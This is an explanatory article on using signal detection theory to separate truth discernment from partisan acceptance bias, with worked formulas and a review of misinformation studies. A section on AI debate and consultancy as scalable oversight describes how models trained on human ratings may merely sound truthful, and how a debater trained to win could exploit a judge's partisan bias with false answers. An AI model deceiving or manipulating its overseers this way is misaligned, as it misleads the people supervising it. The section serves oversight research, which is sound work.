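# Separating truth discernment from partisan acceptance bias when people judge claims

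## What is the difference between telling true from false and favouring one's own side?

Truth discernment is the ability to tell true claims from false ones, whichever side they favour. Partisan acceptance bias is the tendency to hold claims that suit one's own side to a lower standard than other claims. Weak discernment and strong bias both lead to wrong answers when people judge political news, health claims or anything else they already have opinions about, so counting the wrong answers does not show which one caused them. Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate the two. The same problem has since arisen in AI safety research, where some proposals rely on ordinary people, who have opinions of their own, to judge arguments made by AI systems.

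Imagine two judges, Dana and Paul, who vote for the same party. Each reads 80 political headlines, 40 true and 40 false, and calls each one true or false. Half of the true headlines and half of the false ones are congenial (they fit the judge's political side or prior view), and the rest are uncongenial (they conflict with it). The table gives the number of headlines each judge calls true.

| | True, congenial (20) | False, congenial (20) | True, uncongenial (20) | False, uncongenial (20) |
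|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 13 | 7 | 13 | 7 |
| Paul | 19 | 13 | 7 | 1 |

Dana and Paul each get 28 headlines wrong, rejecting 14 true ones and accepting 14 false ones. Dana errs because true and false headlines look rather alike to her, whichever party they favour. Paul accepts 32 of the 40 congenial headlines but only 8 of the 40 uncongenial ones. Within each group, he sorts true from false better than his overall score suggests. Under the standard signal detection model, if he held all 80 headlines to a single intermediate standard, he would make about 21 errors, seven fewer than Dana. He tells true from false better than she does, but loses that advantage by using two standards.

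### Four outcomes and what they reveal

A true-or-false judgment has four possible outcomes. Calling a true claim true is a hit, and calling it false is a miss. Calling a false claim true is a false alarm, and calling it false is a correct rejection. *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* uses these labels, so "falling for misinformation" there means a false alarm. (In *A Signal Detection Approach to Understanding the Identification of Fake News*, Batailler, Brannon and colleagues sometimes describe spotting a fake as the hit, although their equations count real news judged real.) The hit rate is the share of true claims that a person calls true, and the false-alarm rate is the share of false claims that the person calls true. The remaining true claims are misses and the remaining false claims are correct rejections, so these two rates are enough to work out the rates of all four outcomes.

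A high false-alarm rate, meaning that people accept many false claims as true, is ambiguous on its own. Gawronski, Nahon and Ng, in *A Signal-Detection Framework for Misinformation Interventions*, describe two possible causes. People who cannot distinguish true from false will accept many false claims and reject many true ones. People who are inclined to accept nearly everything will also accept many false claims, but they will accept most of the true ones too. This second group has a low acceptance threshold, which is how plausible a claim must seem before a person calls it true. Lowering the threshold raises both hits (true claims accepted) and false alarms, whereas better discernment raises hits relative to false alarms.

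Partisan acceptance bias is the gap between a person's threshold for accepting congenial claims and their higher threshold for accepting uncongenial ones. Gawronski, Nahon and Ng describe the American case, where Democrats have a lower threshold for pro-Democrat information and Republicans have a lower one for pro-Republican information. The same gap can appear on any issue where a person holds a prior belief, so many psychologists use the broader name "myside bias". They also often call discernment "truth sensitivity".

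A person's overall threshold for accepting claims is distinct from the gap between their thresholds for claims that favour their own side and claims that favour the other. Someone can believe claims too readily without favouring either side, and a sceptic can be slightly less strict with claims that favour their own. *Susceptibility to misinformation as a signal detection problem* (Gawronski, Ng and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats discernment, overall threshold and myside bias as separate factors in truth judgments. A high threshold does not imply good discernment. In one study of American partisans that Gawronski, Nahon and Ng discuss, people set a much higher threshold for sharing a political item than for calling it true, yet when deciding what to share they distinguished true items from false ones no better than chance.

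The word "bias" can mislead because in this literature it describes a pattern of answers, whatever the cause. Batailler and colleagues explain that one family of theories holds that people accept congenial news because their political identity is at stake, while another holds that people judge whether something is true partly by whether it fits what they already believe. Both predict a lower threshold for accepting congenial claims. Whether the pattern is also irrational is a separate and harder question.

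### From radar screens to headlines

On a radar operator's screen, aircraft and random noise can look much the same. An operator who reports every flicker will miss no aircraft but will also send fighters after noise, so the number of aircraft reported is a poor measure of how well the operator reads the screen. In 1947 Jess Marcum, a mathematician at the RAND Corporation, wrote a memorandum on the statistics of radar detection which, according to the John Templeton Foundation, laid the groundwork for signal detection theory. The theory was developed in the 1950s at the University of Michigan's Electronic Defense Group. Acoustics Today (2021) recounts how Wesley Peterson and Ted Birdsall worked out the mathematics of ideal detectors there and Spike Tanner applied it to human perception. David Green and John Swets then extended Tanner's ideas into a general theory of how people detect and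 discriminate sensory stimuli. Misinformation researchers still cite Green and Swets's 1966 book, *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics*.

Psychologists had long had a basis for this idea. In 1860 Gustav Fechner, a founder of experimental psychology, proposed that the same weight feels slightly different each time a person lifts it, because the nervous system is noisy. An 18-gram weight will therefore occasionally feel heavier than a 20-gram one. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's entry on signal detection theory stresses that a person who makes this error is reporting a real but mistaken impression, not guessing at random. The frequency of these errors indicates how far apart the two weights feel.

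The encyclopedia's example is a memory test. A person studies 25 faces, sees the same 25 again, and says "yes, I saw this one" to all of them. The person could have a perfect memory, or could remember none of the faces and say yes to everything. Only a test that includes new faces can distinguish the two. Similarly, misinformation researchers would be mistaken to show people only false headlines and treat their rate of belief as a measure of discernment.

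The theory applies to headlines if we replace the strength of a memory with the plausibility of a claim. True headlines seem more plausible to a reader than false ones on average, but some false headlines seem more plausible than some true ones. Discernment is how far apart the true and false headlines lie in plausibility for that reader. To answer yes or no, the reader also needs a threshold, a level of plausibility above which they accept a headline, and the headlines don't determine where that threshold is.

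The theory can be applied to headlines as well as faint tones, even though people reason about headlines, draw on memory, and look at who published them. It applies to any decision with two kinds of item and two opposed answers, as Gawronski, Nahon and Ng note, and does not specify what goes into the impression. Researchers have also used it outside fake news. *Understanding belief in political statements using a model-driven experimental approach*, a registered report (a study whose plan a journal reviews before the data come in), applied it to statements by politicians. Schemer, Tulin and Hameleers (2026), in *The Role of News Consumption in (Mis)Information Identification*, applied it to claims about Russia's war in Ukraine, with 19,037 respondents in 19 countries.

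### What counts as true

Separating the two requires someone other than the person judging the claims to have settled which are true. For political headlines, researchers usually rely on professional fact-checkers. For claims about crime, unemployment or spending, they can use official records, and for scientific claims they use the published literature. For example, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, drew COVID-19 claims from a collection in which experts had checked each claim against scientific journal articles, and kept 121 that were difficult but had a definite answer.

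The requirement limits which claims the method can cover. It suits "homemade cloth masks block fewer aerosols than surgical ones" but not "the government handled the pandemic badly". Much political material falls in between, and Batailler and colleagues acknowledge that partisan outlets often publish stories that are misleading but not entirely false. Discernment in a study therefore means how closely people's judgments agree with a particular outside standard on a particular set of claims.

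### Debate, consultancy and the people who judge them

AI safety researchers came to the subject while looking for ways people could supervise AI systems that know more than they do, a problem called scalable oversight. Developers commonly train AI models by having people rate answers, then training the model to produce answers that earn high ratings (reinforcement learning from human feedback). Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that if raters cannot tell true answers from false ones, this training produces models that merely sound truthful.

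Debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, is one attempt at a remedy. Two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question, and each can attack the other's points. A judge who knows less than either system decides which is right, and developers would train the systems to win. Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. One system proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks, and the first has no answer. The traveller, who is the judge, might never have thought of passports but can follow the exchange and pick a winner. The hope is that lying is harder than refuting a lie, so that a system trained to win learns to tell the truth.

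Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy as a comparison to test whether having an opponent makes a difference. A single AI system (or human expert) argues for one answer, and the judge can question it but hears no opponent. The experimenters assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time. They meant this as a worst-case version of training from human ratings, in which the model sometimes works against the person rating it. Consultancy also resembles ordinary use. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is already in the position of a consultancy judge.

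The outcome of a debate between AI systems depends heavily on the judge, but most early work concentrated on the machines. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, argued that this left out half of the problem, because debate amplifies whatever the judge brings to it. If the judge is biased but willing to adjust when the bias is exposed, an honest debater can expose it, and the verdict may be better than any the judge could have reached alone. But debate would worsen the decisions of a judge whose confirmation bias is so strong that they readily accept misleading evidence for a favoured view and ignore every rebuttal. The best strategy for a debater that aims only to win would then be to exploit the bias, and training will find that strategy.

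This led them to expect a cut-off in judging ability, with debate working for judges above it and failing for judges below it. They said this was only an intuition. The middle region might be very wide, or the required ability might vary so much between questions that even strong judges would fall short on many of them. They also did not know whether people are above or below the cut-off, and they thought only experiments could settle this. Because the AI systems of 2019 could not debate in natural language, they proposed using people as the debaters too. The experimenters would have to know the right answer without the judge knowing it, although debate is ultimately meant to settle questions nobody can already answer. Where no proof existed, an answer that experts agreed on would do. As an optional extra, they suggested tasks that touch on known biases, to learn whether judges can set a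 bias aside once a debater has pointed it out.

For some years, experimenters mostly did not study the extra acceptance people give to claims that fit their existing views. Michael and colleagues used questions about science fiction stories that the judges had not read, which kept prior opinion out almost completely. In 91% of their debates, the judge began within five percentage points of even odds. That is a sensible way to isolate the effect of the arguments, but it cannot show what happens when the judge already has a view. Rahman and colleagues deliberately recruited judges who already had one, 34 people with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) collected 507 human judgments on little-known scientific and technological developments, and was designed so that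 roughly half of the judges started from a false general belief about the topic. In both studies, human judges became more accurate after debate.

Opinionated judges can improve like this for different reasons. Suppose Dana and Paul each watch debates about their 80 headlines, and each goes from 28 errors to 21. Dana didn't favour either party and her threshold was already in the middle, so she must have become better at telling true from false. Paul could have made the same gain without any improvement in discernment, by holding both parties' headlines to one standard. A judge who had been too trusting of every claim might improve by becoming more suspicious of everything, particularly if the base rate (the share of claims in the set that are true) was low.

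These gains would not be equally useful to someone supervising an AI system. Paul's would not help him on a technical question in which his party has no stake, while Dana's might carry over. A dishonest debater's best strategy against Paul before he improved would be to make the false answer sound like something his party would say, but this would not help against Dana. Overall accuracy, which both studies report as their main result, rises by the same amount in either case.

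## How are discernment and acceptance bias calculated from people's answers?

A researcher can calculate both measures from the hit rate and the false-alarm rate for each group of claims, plus an assumption about how plausibility varies from claim to claim. The assumption lets the researcher convert the two rates into distances on a scale that nobody can observe.

### The model behind the formulas

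The standard model places true and false claims on one scale of plausibility, where they overlap. It assumes that the plausibility of each kind follows a bell curve (the normal distribution) and that the two curves are equally wide. The hit rate is the share of true claims above the reader's threshold, and the false-alarm rate is the share of false claims above it.

The scale has no natural unit, so researchers measure distances along it in standard deviations of the curves. The standard deviation measures a curve's width, and about 68% of a bell curve lies within one standard deviation of its centre. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give an example in which the lower curve is centred at 0, the upper curve is centred at 2, and the threshold is at 0.5. Then 93.32% of the upper curve and 30.85% of the lower curve lie above the threshold. A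 researcher starts with the two percentages and has to calculate the distances from them.

The z-transform converts a proportion p into z(p), the point on a standard bell curve (centre 0, standard deviation 1) with a proportion p of the area under the curve to its left. So z(.50) is 0, z(.84) is about 1, z(.16) is about −1 and z(.975) is 1.96. Excel calculates it with NORM.S.INV and the statistics language R with qnorm. The transform stretches the ends of the percentage scale, so going from 50% to 60% adds 0.25 to z, while going from 89% to 99% adds 1.10.

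The formula for discernment follows in two steps. Measure everything from the centre of the false curve, and call the position of the threshold k. The share of false claims above the threshold is the false-alarm rate (FA), which puts k at −z(FA). The share of true claims above it is the hit rate (H), which puts the centre of the true curve z(H) above k. The distance between the two centres is d′ (d-prime), the index of discernment:

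d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

The index of the acceptance threshold, c, is the distance from the midpoint between the two curves to the threshold. The midpoint lies at half of d′, and subtracting that from k gives

c = −0.5 × [z(H) + z(FA)]

In Stanislaw and Todorov's example, z(H) is 1.5 and z(FA) is −0.5, so d′ is 2 and c is −0.5. This judge is lenient, because the threshold is half a standard deviation below the midpoint. When c is 0, a judge rejects true claims as often as they accept false ones. A positive c means the judge is stricter and rejects true claims more often than they accept false ones.

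Batailler and colleagues illustrate the scales with extreme values. A judge with a hit rate of .99 and a false-alarm rate of .01 has a d′ of 4.65. A judge who accepts 99% of both true and false claims has a d′ of 0 and a c of −2.33.

Two people who discriminate equally well can get different percentages of correct answers if their biases differ. *Signal Detection Theory* (Wixted, 2026) compares two people taking a face-memory test. The first correctly classifies 84% of the old faces and 84% of the new ones. The second recognises 98% of the old faces but also says "old" to half of the new ones, and so scores only 74% overall. Both have a d′ of about 2, so the second person's memory is no worse. They differ only in c, which is 0 for the first and about −1 for the second.

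Stanislaw and Todorov warn that some authors leave out the minus sign in the formula for c, so that a positive value means leniency. Wixted's entry contains both versions, one in its text and one in its tables. Older studies often use another index, β, which is the height of the true curve at the threshold divided by the height of the false curve there. Its natural logarithm equals c multiplied by d′, so β changes when discernment changes, even if c doesn't. This is one reason many methodologists now prefer c.

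### Bias as the gap between two thresholds

To measure partisan acceptance bias, researchers calculate c twice, once from the answers to congenial claims and once from the answers to uncongenial ones:

partisan acceptance bias = c for uncongenial claims − c for congenial claims

A positive result means that the judge sets a lower threshold for accepting congenial claims than uncongenial ones. Some papers word the subtraction the other way round. Gawronski, Ng and Luke word it both ways in *Truth Sensitivity and Partisan Bias in Responses to Misinformation*, and *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* puts the congenial threshold first. In both papers, higher scores on the index still mean more bias, so the stated direction of the score is a safer guide than the order of the words.

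Suppose a judge called Maya reads 400 headlines, 100 in each of the four groups. She rates as true 70 of the true congenial headlines, 40 of the false congenial ones, 46 of the true uncongenial ones and 19 of the false uncongenial ones.

| | H | FA | z(H) | z(FA) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congenial | .70 | .40 | 0.524 | −0.253 | 0.78 | −0.14 |
| Uncongenial | .46 | .19 | −0.100 | −0.878 | 0.78 | 0.49 |

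For the congenial headlines, d′ is 0.524 − (−0.253), or 0.78, and c is −0.5 × (0.524 − 0.253), or −0.14. For the uncongenial ones, d′ is −0.100 − (−0.878), again 0.78, and c is −0.5 × (−0.100 − 0.878), or 0.49. Maya's bias is 0.62. (Subtracting the rounded thresholds would give 0.63.)

Maya's discernment is the same whether or not the headlines suit her side. She accepts false headlines more than twice as often when they suit her side, but she also accepts many more of the true ones, and the two increases match. Someone who looked only at the false headlines she accepted might wrongly conclude that her judgment is worse when her own party is involved.

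Maya might apply a lower threshold to congenial headlines, or she might apply the same threshold to every headline but find congenial ones, true and false alike, 0.62 standard deviations more plausible. Her answers, and therefore c, would be exactly the same in both cases. Batailler and colleagues make this point about headlines that people have seen before, where familiarity might either lower the threshold or make the headline seem more plausible. "A lower threshold" is shorthand for either explanation.

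Hit and false-alarm rates need to be calculated separately for congenial and uncongenial headlines, because pooling the headlines can hide bias and understate discernment. Paul, the partisan judge who accepted 32 of 40 congenial headlines and 8 of 40 uncongenial ones, has a d′ of 1.26 within each group and a bias of 2.03. If a researcher pools all 80 headlines first, Paul's hit rate is .65 and his false-alarm rate is .35, which gives a d′ of 0.77 and a c of 0. These are the same figures as for Dana, who has no bias and weaker discernment. At more ordinary levels of bias, pooling lowers d′ only slightly, as with Maya, whose d′ falls from 0.78 to 0.74. To measure overall discernment without this problem, Gawronski and colleagues calculate d′ for each group and average the two.

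### When a judge accepts everything or nothing

The formulas don't give finite values if a judge accepts all the claims in a group or none of them, because z(1) is infinite and z(0) is minus infinity. This happens often in small experiments. It's also more likely for people with very high or very low thresholds, such as strong partisans, who may reject every false headline from the other side.

The usual remedy is to replace a rate of 0 with 1/(2N) and a rate of 1 with 1 − 1/(2N), where N is the number of claims in the group. Gawronski and colleagues used 15 headlines per group, so a rate of 0 became .033 and a rate of 1 became .967. They had not foreseen the problem when they registered the analysis plan for their first experiment, but added the correction to the plans for the later ones. *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* used 20 headlines per group, which makes the replacement values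 .025 and .975.

Wixted illustrates the correction with a person who recognises all 25 old faces in a test. That person would probably have missed one eventually if shown more faces, so the true rate is below 1. It is probably above 24/25, or .96, because the person missed none of the 25. The correction uses the midpoint, .98.

This correction is a convention, not a measurement, and it can noticeably affect the result. Paul accepted 19 of the 20 true congenial headlines. If he had accepted the twentieth, the corrected hit rate would be .975 and his d′ for congenial headlines would rise from 1.26 to 1.57. In the middle of the range, one more acceptance, say 14 instead of 13, would raise d′ by only 0.14.

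Stanislaw and Todorov describe an alternative, the loglinear correction. The researcher adds 0.5 to both the number of hits and the number of false alarms, and 1 to both the number of true claims and the number of false claims, before calculating rates. Its advocates do this for every judge, including those without extreme rates. Stanislaw and Todorov cite evidence that the 1/(2N) method gives biased estimates of discernment and may be less satisfactory than the loglinear correction, although it is more common. Wixted advises looking at the experiment first. If many participants have rates of 0 or 1, the task may be too easy or have too few items, and fixing that would be better than relying on a correction.

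### Using ratings to trace a ROC curve

Yes-or-no answers show how a person judges claims at only one threshold. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold. Researchers could trace this curve by testing the same person several times, with instructions to be lenient, then neutral, then strict. They can also trace it from a single test by collecting ratings of confidence or accuracy.

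Suppose Maya had rated each congenial headline from 1 ("certainly false") to 4 ("certainly true"). The researcher first counts every rating above 1 as a "true" answer and calculates the two rates, then does the same for ratings above 2 and for ratings above 3. Each cutoff gives one point on the curve, so four ratings give three points, and r ratings give r − 1.

| Ratings counted as "true" | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
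|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3 and 4 | .90 | .69 | 0.79 |
| 3 and 4 | .70 | .40 | 0.78 |
| 4 only | .35 | .12 | 0.79 |

The three rows range from accepting almost anything to accepting only what seems certain, but d′ hardly changes. The point for Maya's uncongenial headlines, with a hit rate of .46 and a false-alarm rate of .19, lies on the same curve. Partisan acceptance bias shows up as movement along a curve. A difference in discernment would put the congenial and uncongenial points on separate curves, with the better one closer to the top left corner, where the hit rate is high and the false-alarm rate is low.

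The area under the curve is a second measure of discernment. It is the probability that a randomly chosen true claim seems more plausible to the judge than a randomly chosen false one. It runs from .5, for a judge who cannot tell true from false, to 1, for a perfect judge. Under the equal-variance model the area equals Φ(d′/√2), where Φ reverses the z-transform, turning a z-score back into a proportion. For Maya the area is .71, so she should pick the true headline about 71% of the time when shown one true and one false congenial headline side by side.

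The simplest way to estimate the area is to join the points with straight lines. This gives a slightly low estimate, .69 for the three points above, because it leaves out the area between the lines and the curve. Researchers therefore often fit a smooth curve. Wixted recommends the area for applied work because, unlike d′, it hardly depends on the shape of the two distributions.

Researchers can also use ratings to check the model. If they convert the rates to z-scores before plotting them, the points should fall on a straight line whose slope is the width of the false curve divided by the width of the true one. A slope of 1 means the widths are equal. Yes-or-no answers can't be used to test the assumption of equal widths because they yield only one point, and a line with a slope of 1 can be drawn through any point. If the widths differ, d′ changes with the threshold even when discernment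 is constant.

### Estimating everything in one regression

Calculating d′ and c separately for each person doesn't account for differences between headlines. Some false headlines fool nearly everyone, and with 15 or 20 headlines in a group, two or three of these can shift the result. In *A Tutorial for Deception Detection Analysis*, Zloteanu and Vuorre (2024) criticise lie detection research for averaging answers before analysing them, because this overlooks sources of variation and can confuse bias with the ability to tell lies from truths. They recommend a regression on the individual answers.

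The regression predicts whether a judge will call a given claim true. It is a probit regression, meaning that it works on the z-scores of probabilities and so on the same scale as d′ and c:

z(probability of answering "true") = b₀ + b₁ × truth + b₂ × congeniality + b₃ × truth × congeniality

If truth is coded as +½ for true claims and −½ for false ones, and congeniality as +½ for congenial claims and −½ for uncongenial ones, the coefficients correspond to the quantities from the formulas.

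| Coefficient | Meaning | Maya's value |
|---|---|---|
| b₀, the intercept | Average threshold with its sign reversed (−c) | −0.18 |
| b₁, truth | Average d′ | 0.78 |
| b₂, congeniality | Partisan acceptance bias | 0.62 |
| b₃, the interaction | d′ for congenial minus d′ for uncongenial claims | 0.00 |

For a true congenial headline, the equation gives −0.18 + 0.39 + 0.31 = 0.52, the z-score of Maya's hit rate of .70. The coefficient b₂ measures acceptance bias because it raises acceptance of true and false claims equally, as a lower threshold would. If congeniality raised acceptance of true claims more than false ones, b₃ would reflect the difference as better discernment among congenial claims.

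These meanings depend on how true and false claims are coded. Many researchers code true claims as 1 and false claims as 0, as in the equation in *Understanding belief in political statements using a model-driven experimental approach*. The threshold in that equation is the distance from the centre of the false curve, not from the midpoint. The congeniality coefficient then reflects only the change in false alarms, and it equals the bias defined above only if the interaction is zero.

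A mixed-effects version adds terms for individual judges and claims. Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2024) used one in *Susceptibility to online misinformation* to analyse 256,337 judgments by 11,561 people in 31 experiments. Their model included a separate threshold and level of discernment for each person and a general believability for each headline, and it let every coefficient vary between experiments. The model assumes that these individual values follow bell curves and estimates the width of each curve. It draws the estimate for someone who accepted every headline towards the group's typical value, so that person needs no special correction.

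The regression and the formulas measure the same things but can give different numbers. In the data that Sultan and colleagues pooled, people were right about 68.5% of true headlines and 67.2% of false ones. Putting those averages into the formula gives a d′ of about 0.93, but the regression's estimate was 1.19. At least part of the gap arises because d′ is measured in standard deviations. The regression separates out the differences among people and headlines, which leaves a narrower curve with a smaller standard deviation, so the same distance equals more standard deviations.

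Researchers usually report each coefficient with a range of uncertainty. For example, in the control group of *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias*, the coefficient for congeniality was 0.21, with a 95% credible interval (the range that contains the true value with 95% probability, given the model and the data) from 0.16 to 0.26. This interval is well above zero, so these participants accepted congenial headlines more readily. The interaction was −0.08, with an interval from −0.19 to 0.02. That interval includes zero, so the result is compatible with no difference in discernment, but also with somewhat worse discernment for congenial headlines.

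The sizes of these coefficients are hard to compare across studies because researchers scale congeniality differently. In their meta-analysis, Sultan and colleagues graded headlines in seven steps from strongly uncongenial to strongly congenial, and their coefficient corresponds to a change of two standard deviations on that scale. The coefficient in the Argentine study of politicians' statements corresponds to a change of one standard deviation. A coefficient of 0.3 would therefore mean roughly twice as large a bias in the Argentine study as in the meta-analysis.

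## Does partisanship weaken discernment or lower the bar for congenial claims?

Partisanship mostly lowers the bar for congenial claims. People tell true from false about as well among congenial claims as among uncongenial ones, and sometimes slightly better, but they accept many more of the congenial claims, whether true or false. This pattern appears even in data from researchers who concluded that partisan bias explains little about belief in fake news. Those researchers and their critics largely agree about the numbers but disagree about which one should be called "partisan bias".

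### Two definitions of partisan bias

In 2019 the psychologists Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published *Lazy, Not Biased*, based on two studies with about 3,400 participants in all. Participants rated the accuracy of real and fake headlines, some favourable to Republicans and some to Democrats. They also took the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles with tempting wrong answers. For example, if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, the ball costs 5 cents, not the 10 cents that first comes to mind.

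Pennycook and Rand used the test to compare two explanations of why people believe fake news. If people fail to stop and think, high scorers should be better at spotting fakes. If people use reasoning to defend their party, high scorers should be more likely to believe fakes that favour their own party. High scorers were better at telling real headlines from fake ones, and they were less inclined to believe fake headlines whichever side the headlines favoured. Pennycook and Rand concluded that "lazy thinking" explains belief in fake news better than partisan bias does.

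Pennycook and Rand's 2021 review, *The Psychology of Fake News*, added a more direct test, using pooled data from 14 studies with 15,442 participants. People were better at telling real news from fake when the news suited their side. Pennycook and Rand reasoned that people would be worse at this if partisanship made them fall for fake news, so they again dismissed partisan bias as a major cause.

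In *Partisan Bias in the Identification of Fake News*, Gawronski replied that discernment was the wrong place to look for partisan bias. He defines the bias as a tendency to accept congenial news and dismiss uncongenial news, whether or not the news is true. A person with this tendency judges congenial real news more accurately and congenial fake news less accurately. With uncongenial news, accuracy falls for real news and rises for fake news. The gain and loss offset each other in both cases, so the bias need not produce any difference in discernment.

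A person who accepts every congenial headline and rejects every uncongenial one is judging only by party. This person has no discernment within either group of headlines, so discernment doesn't differ between the groups, and Pennycook and Rand's test would detect no partisan bias.

Gawronski also pointed to the pooled data in Pennycook and Rand's 2021 review. Congeniality raised belief in headlines, real and fake together, by about 0.70 in standardised units, by far the largest of the four effects in their figure. The effect of reflection on discernment, which they had stressed, was about 0.45.

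Pennycook and Rand replied in *Lack of Partisan Bias in the Identification of Fake (Versus Real) News*, where they kept their focus on how well people tell fake news from real. They don't deny that people believe congenial news more readily, but they call this an effect of political concordance on "overall belief". A tendency that increases belief in both real and fake news does not explain why people mistake one for the other. They had also argued that the effect need not come from motivated reasoning (reasoning towards a conclusion one wants), and Gawronski agrees with them on that point.

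Their position is about more than wording, as the example of Maya, an invented judge, shows. She read 100 headlines of each kind. Her discernment was the same for congenial and uncongenial headlines, and her bias was 0.62. The second column of figures gives the errors she could expect if she had the same discernment but used a single threshold midway between her two.

| Maya's errors | With her two thresholds | With one threshold |
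|---|---|---|
| Congenial falsehoods accepted | 40 | 28.6 |
| Uncongenial falsehoods accepted | 19 | 28.6 |
| Congenial truths rejected | 30 | 41.6 |
| Uncongenial truths rejected | 54 | 41.6 |
| All errors | 143 | 140.4 |

Removing Maya's bias would hardly reduce the number of falsehoods she believes, which would go from 59 to about 57. It would change which ones she believes. Someone whose only aim is for people to believe fewer false things could reasonably care more about her discernment. (A very large bias is more costly, as Paul's seven avoidable errors out of 28 showed.)

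But the gap still matters, because two people with Maya's thresholds and opposite politics would disagree about many headlines, and anyone who wanted to mislead either of them would know which falsehoods to choose. Comparing discernment can't reveal this. Gawronski therefore has the better argument about what to call partisan bias, but Pennycook and Rand are right that we can't infer much from the bias alone about how much false news a person believes in total.

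### The 2019 data, analysed again

Batailler and colleagues used the data from *Lazy, Not Biased* to calculate d′ and c for each participant, separately for congenial and uncongenial headlines. Participants had answered on a four-point scale, which the researchers reduced to "real" or "fake" because each person had judged too few headlines for a ROC curve. The table gives three effect sizes as generalised eta squared, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores associated with a factor. By convention, .01 is a small effect and .06 is a medium one.

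| Effect | Study 1 | Study 2 | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold for congenial headlines | .088 | .028 | .040 |
| Better discernment for congenial headlines | .044 | .004 | .010 |
| Better discernment with higher reflection scores | .037 | .022 | .026 |

Pennycook and Rand were right that reflective people discern better and that discernment is, if anything, better for congenial news. But the gap in thresholds is the largest effect in each column, and the only one close to medium size in the combined data.

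Reflective people had the same gap as everyone else, which explains how Pennycook and Rand could miss it in 2019. They had asked whether good reasoners are *more* partisan in what they believe, an idea that Batailler and colleagues call motivated reflection, and found that they are not. But if good and poor reasoners favour their own side to the same degree, comparing them by reflection score will not show that either group does so.

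Batailler and colleagues warn against relying too heavily on these results because the studies used few headlines and most of the effects were small. Also, as in most research on fake news, the false stories appeared under the name of a dubious outlet and the true ones under the name of a mainstream outlet. A participant could therefore get a high d′ by trusting familiar names, without weighing the claims.

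### Headlines without a source

Gawronski and colleagues removed the outlets' names from the headlines. They collected true headlines from organisations such as CNN, Fox News and the Associated Press, and false ones from fact-checking sites such as Snopes and PolitiFact. They dropped true headlines that nearly everyone would know. They also dropped headlines of the form "Senator A said X", because participants might not know whether to judge X itself or whether the senator had said it. In a pilot study, 240 liberals and conservatives rated the slant of the remaining headlines, and the researchers kept only those that both camps saw as favouring the same party. This left 60 headlines, 15 for each combination of truth and slant, roughly matched between the parties for familiarity.

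In June 2021, 189 Democrats and 184 Republicans read these headlines in the first of four experiments. Of these participants, 185 were randomly assigned to judge whether each claim was true and 188 to say whether they would share the story online.

Congeniality affected the threshold, c, but had no detectable effect on d′. The F statistic, which compares the variation linked to a factor with the variation expected from chance alone, was 382 for c and below 1 for d′. Partial eta squared for c was .51, which means that congeniality accounted for about half of the variation in thresholds that remained after the researchers set aside other sources, such as stable differences between people. These figures combine both tasks. Among the people who judged truth, F for c was 260 and partial eta squared was .59.

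The .51 is not directly comparable with the .040 in the 2019 data, so it does not indicate a bias twelve times as large. The .040 is a generalised eta squared, which keeps stable differences between people in the total variance and so gives a much smaller number for the same gap.

Any difference in discernment between the two kinds of headline is likely to be small, although a nonsignificant result does not prove that discernment was identical. In the last of the four experiments, where the averages are available as numbers, d′ for truth judgments was 0.58 for congenial headlines and 0.55 for uncongenial ones. The thresholds were −0.23 for congenial headlines and 0.57 for uncongenial ones, a gap of 0.80.

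People with better discernment were also no less biased. Across the four experiments, the correlation between discernment and bias in truth judgments ranged from −.02 to .17. This counts against the idea that partisanship works mainly by weakening discernment, because the most biased participants should then have been the worst at telling true from false.

The people who decided what to share showed about as much bias as the other group, but they also showed the pattern already described for sharing, with a much higher threshold and discernment close to zero for both congenial and uncongenial headlines. They were assigned to this group at random and saw the same headlines, so they could presumably tell true from false as well as the others, but they didn't choose what to share on that basis. A low d′ can therefore mean either that people cannot tell true claims from false ones or that the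 difference matters little to the question they are answering.

### How large the gap is

In the political study in *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?*, 274 participants (141 Democrats and 133 Republicans) judged 80 headlines shown without sources. Their mean d′ was 0.52 and their mean bias was 0.66. They called 46% of the true headlines and 28% of the false ones true, so they were right about 59% of the time, not much better than chance.

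The bias scores varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.70, slightly more than the mean. If the scores follow a bell curve, about one participant in six had no bias or leaned towards the other side. Some of that spread must be noise, since each threshold was estimated from only 40 answers.

In *When Politics Trumps Truth*, a study of Americans before the 2020 presidential election, Michael Schwalbe and colleagues (2024) found that political fit influenced whether people believed a headline more than truth did. On the same plausibility scale, being true raised the average participant's rating of a headline by 0.52 standard deviations, while suiting the participant's party raised it by 0.66. They call this a "concordance-over-truth" bias.

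Whether truth or party has the larger effect depends heavily on which headlines the researchers choose. Leaving out truths that everyone knows, as Gawronski and colleagues did, shrinks the effect of truth, and keeping only headlines with an obvious slant enlarges the effect of party. In a second study in *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?*, 222 British and American participants, some in favour of COVID-19 vaccines and some against, judged 80 statements about the vaccines. This time truth had the larger effect, at 1.21, compared with 0.90 for agreement with the participant's own view. Discernment was more than twice as high as in the political study, and the bias was also larger.

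The finding also holds beyond American headlines. *Understanding belief in political statements using a model-driven experimental approach* tested it on 1,353 Argentines, 722 of whom would vote for the main centre-left coalition and 631 for its centre-right rival. They judged 30 statements by politicians, half of them true according to the fact-checking organisation Chequeado. A separate group of about 1,200 people had rated how well each statement fitted the views of each coalition's voters, so the researchers could measure congeniality on a scale rather than as a yes or no.

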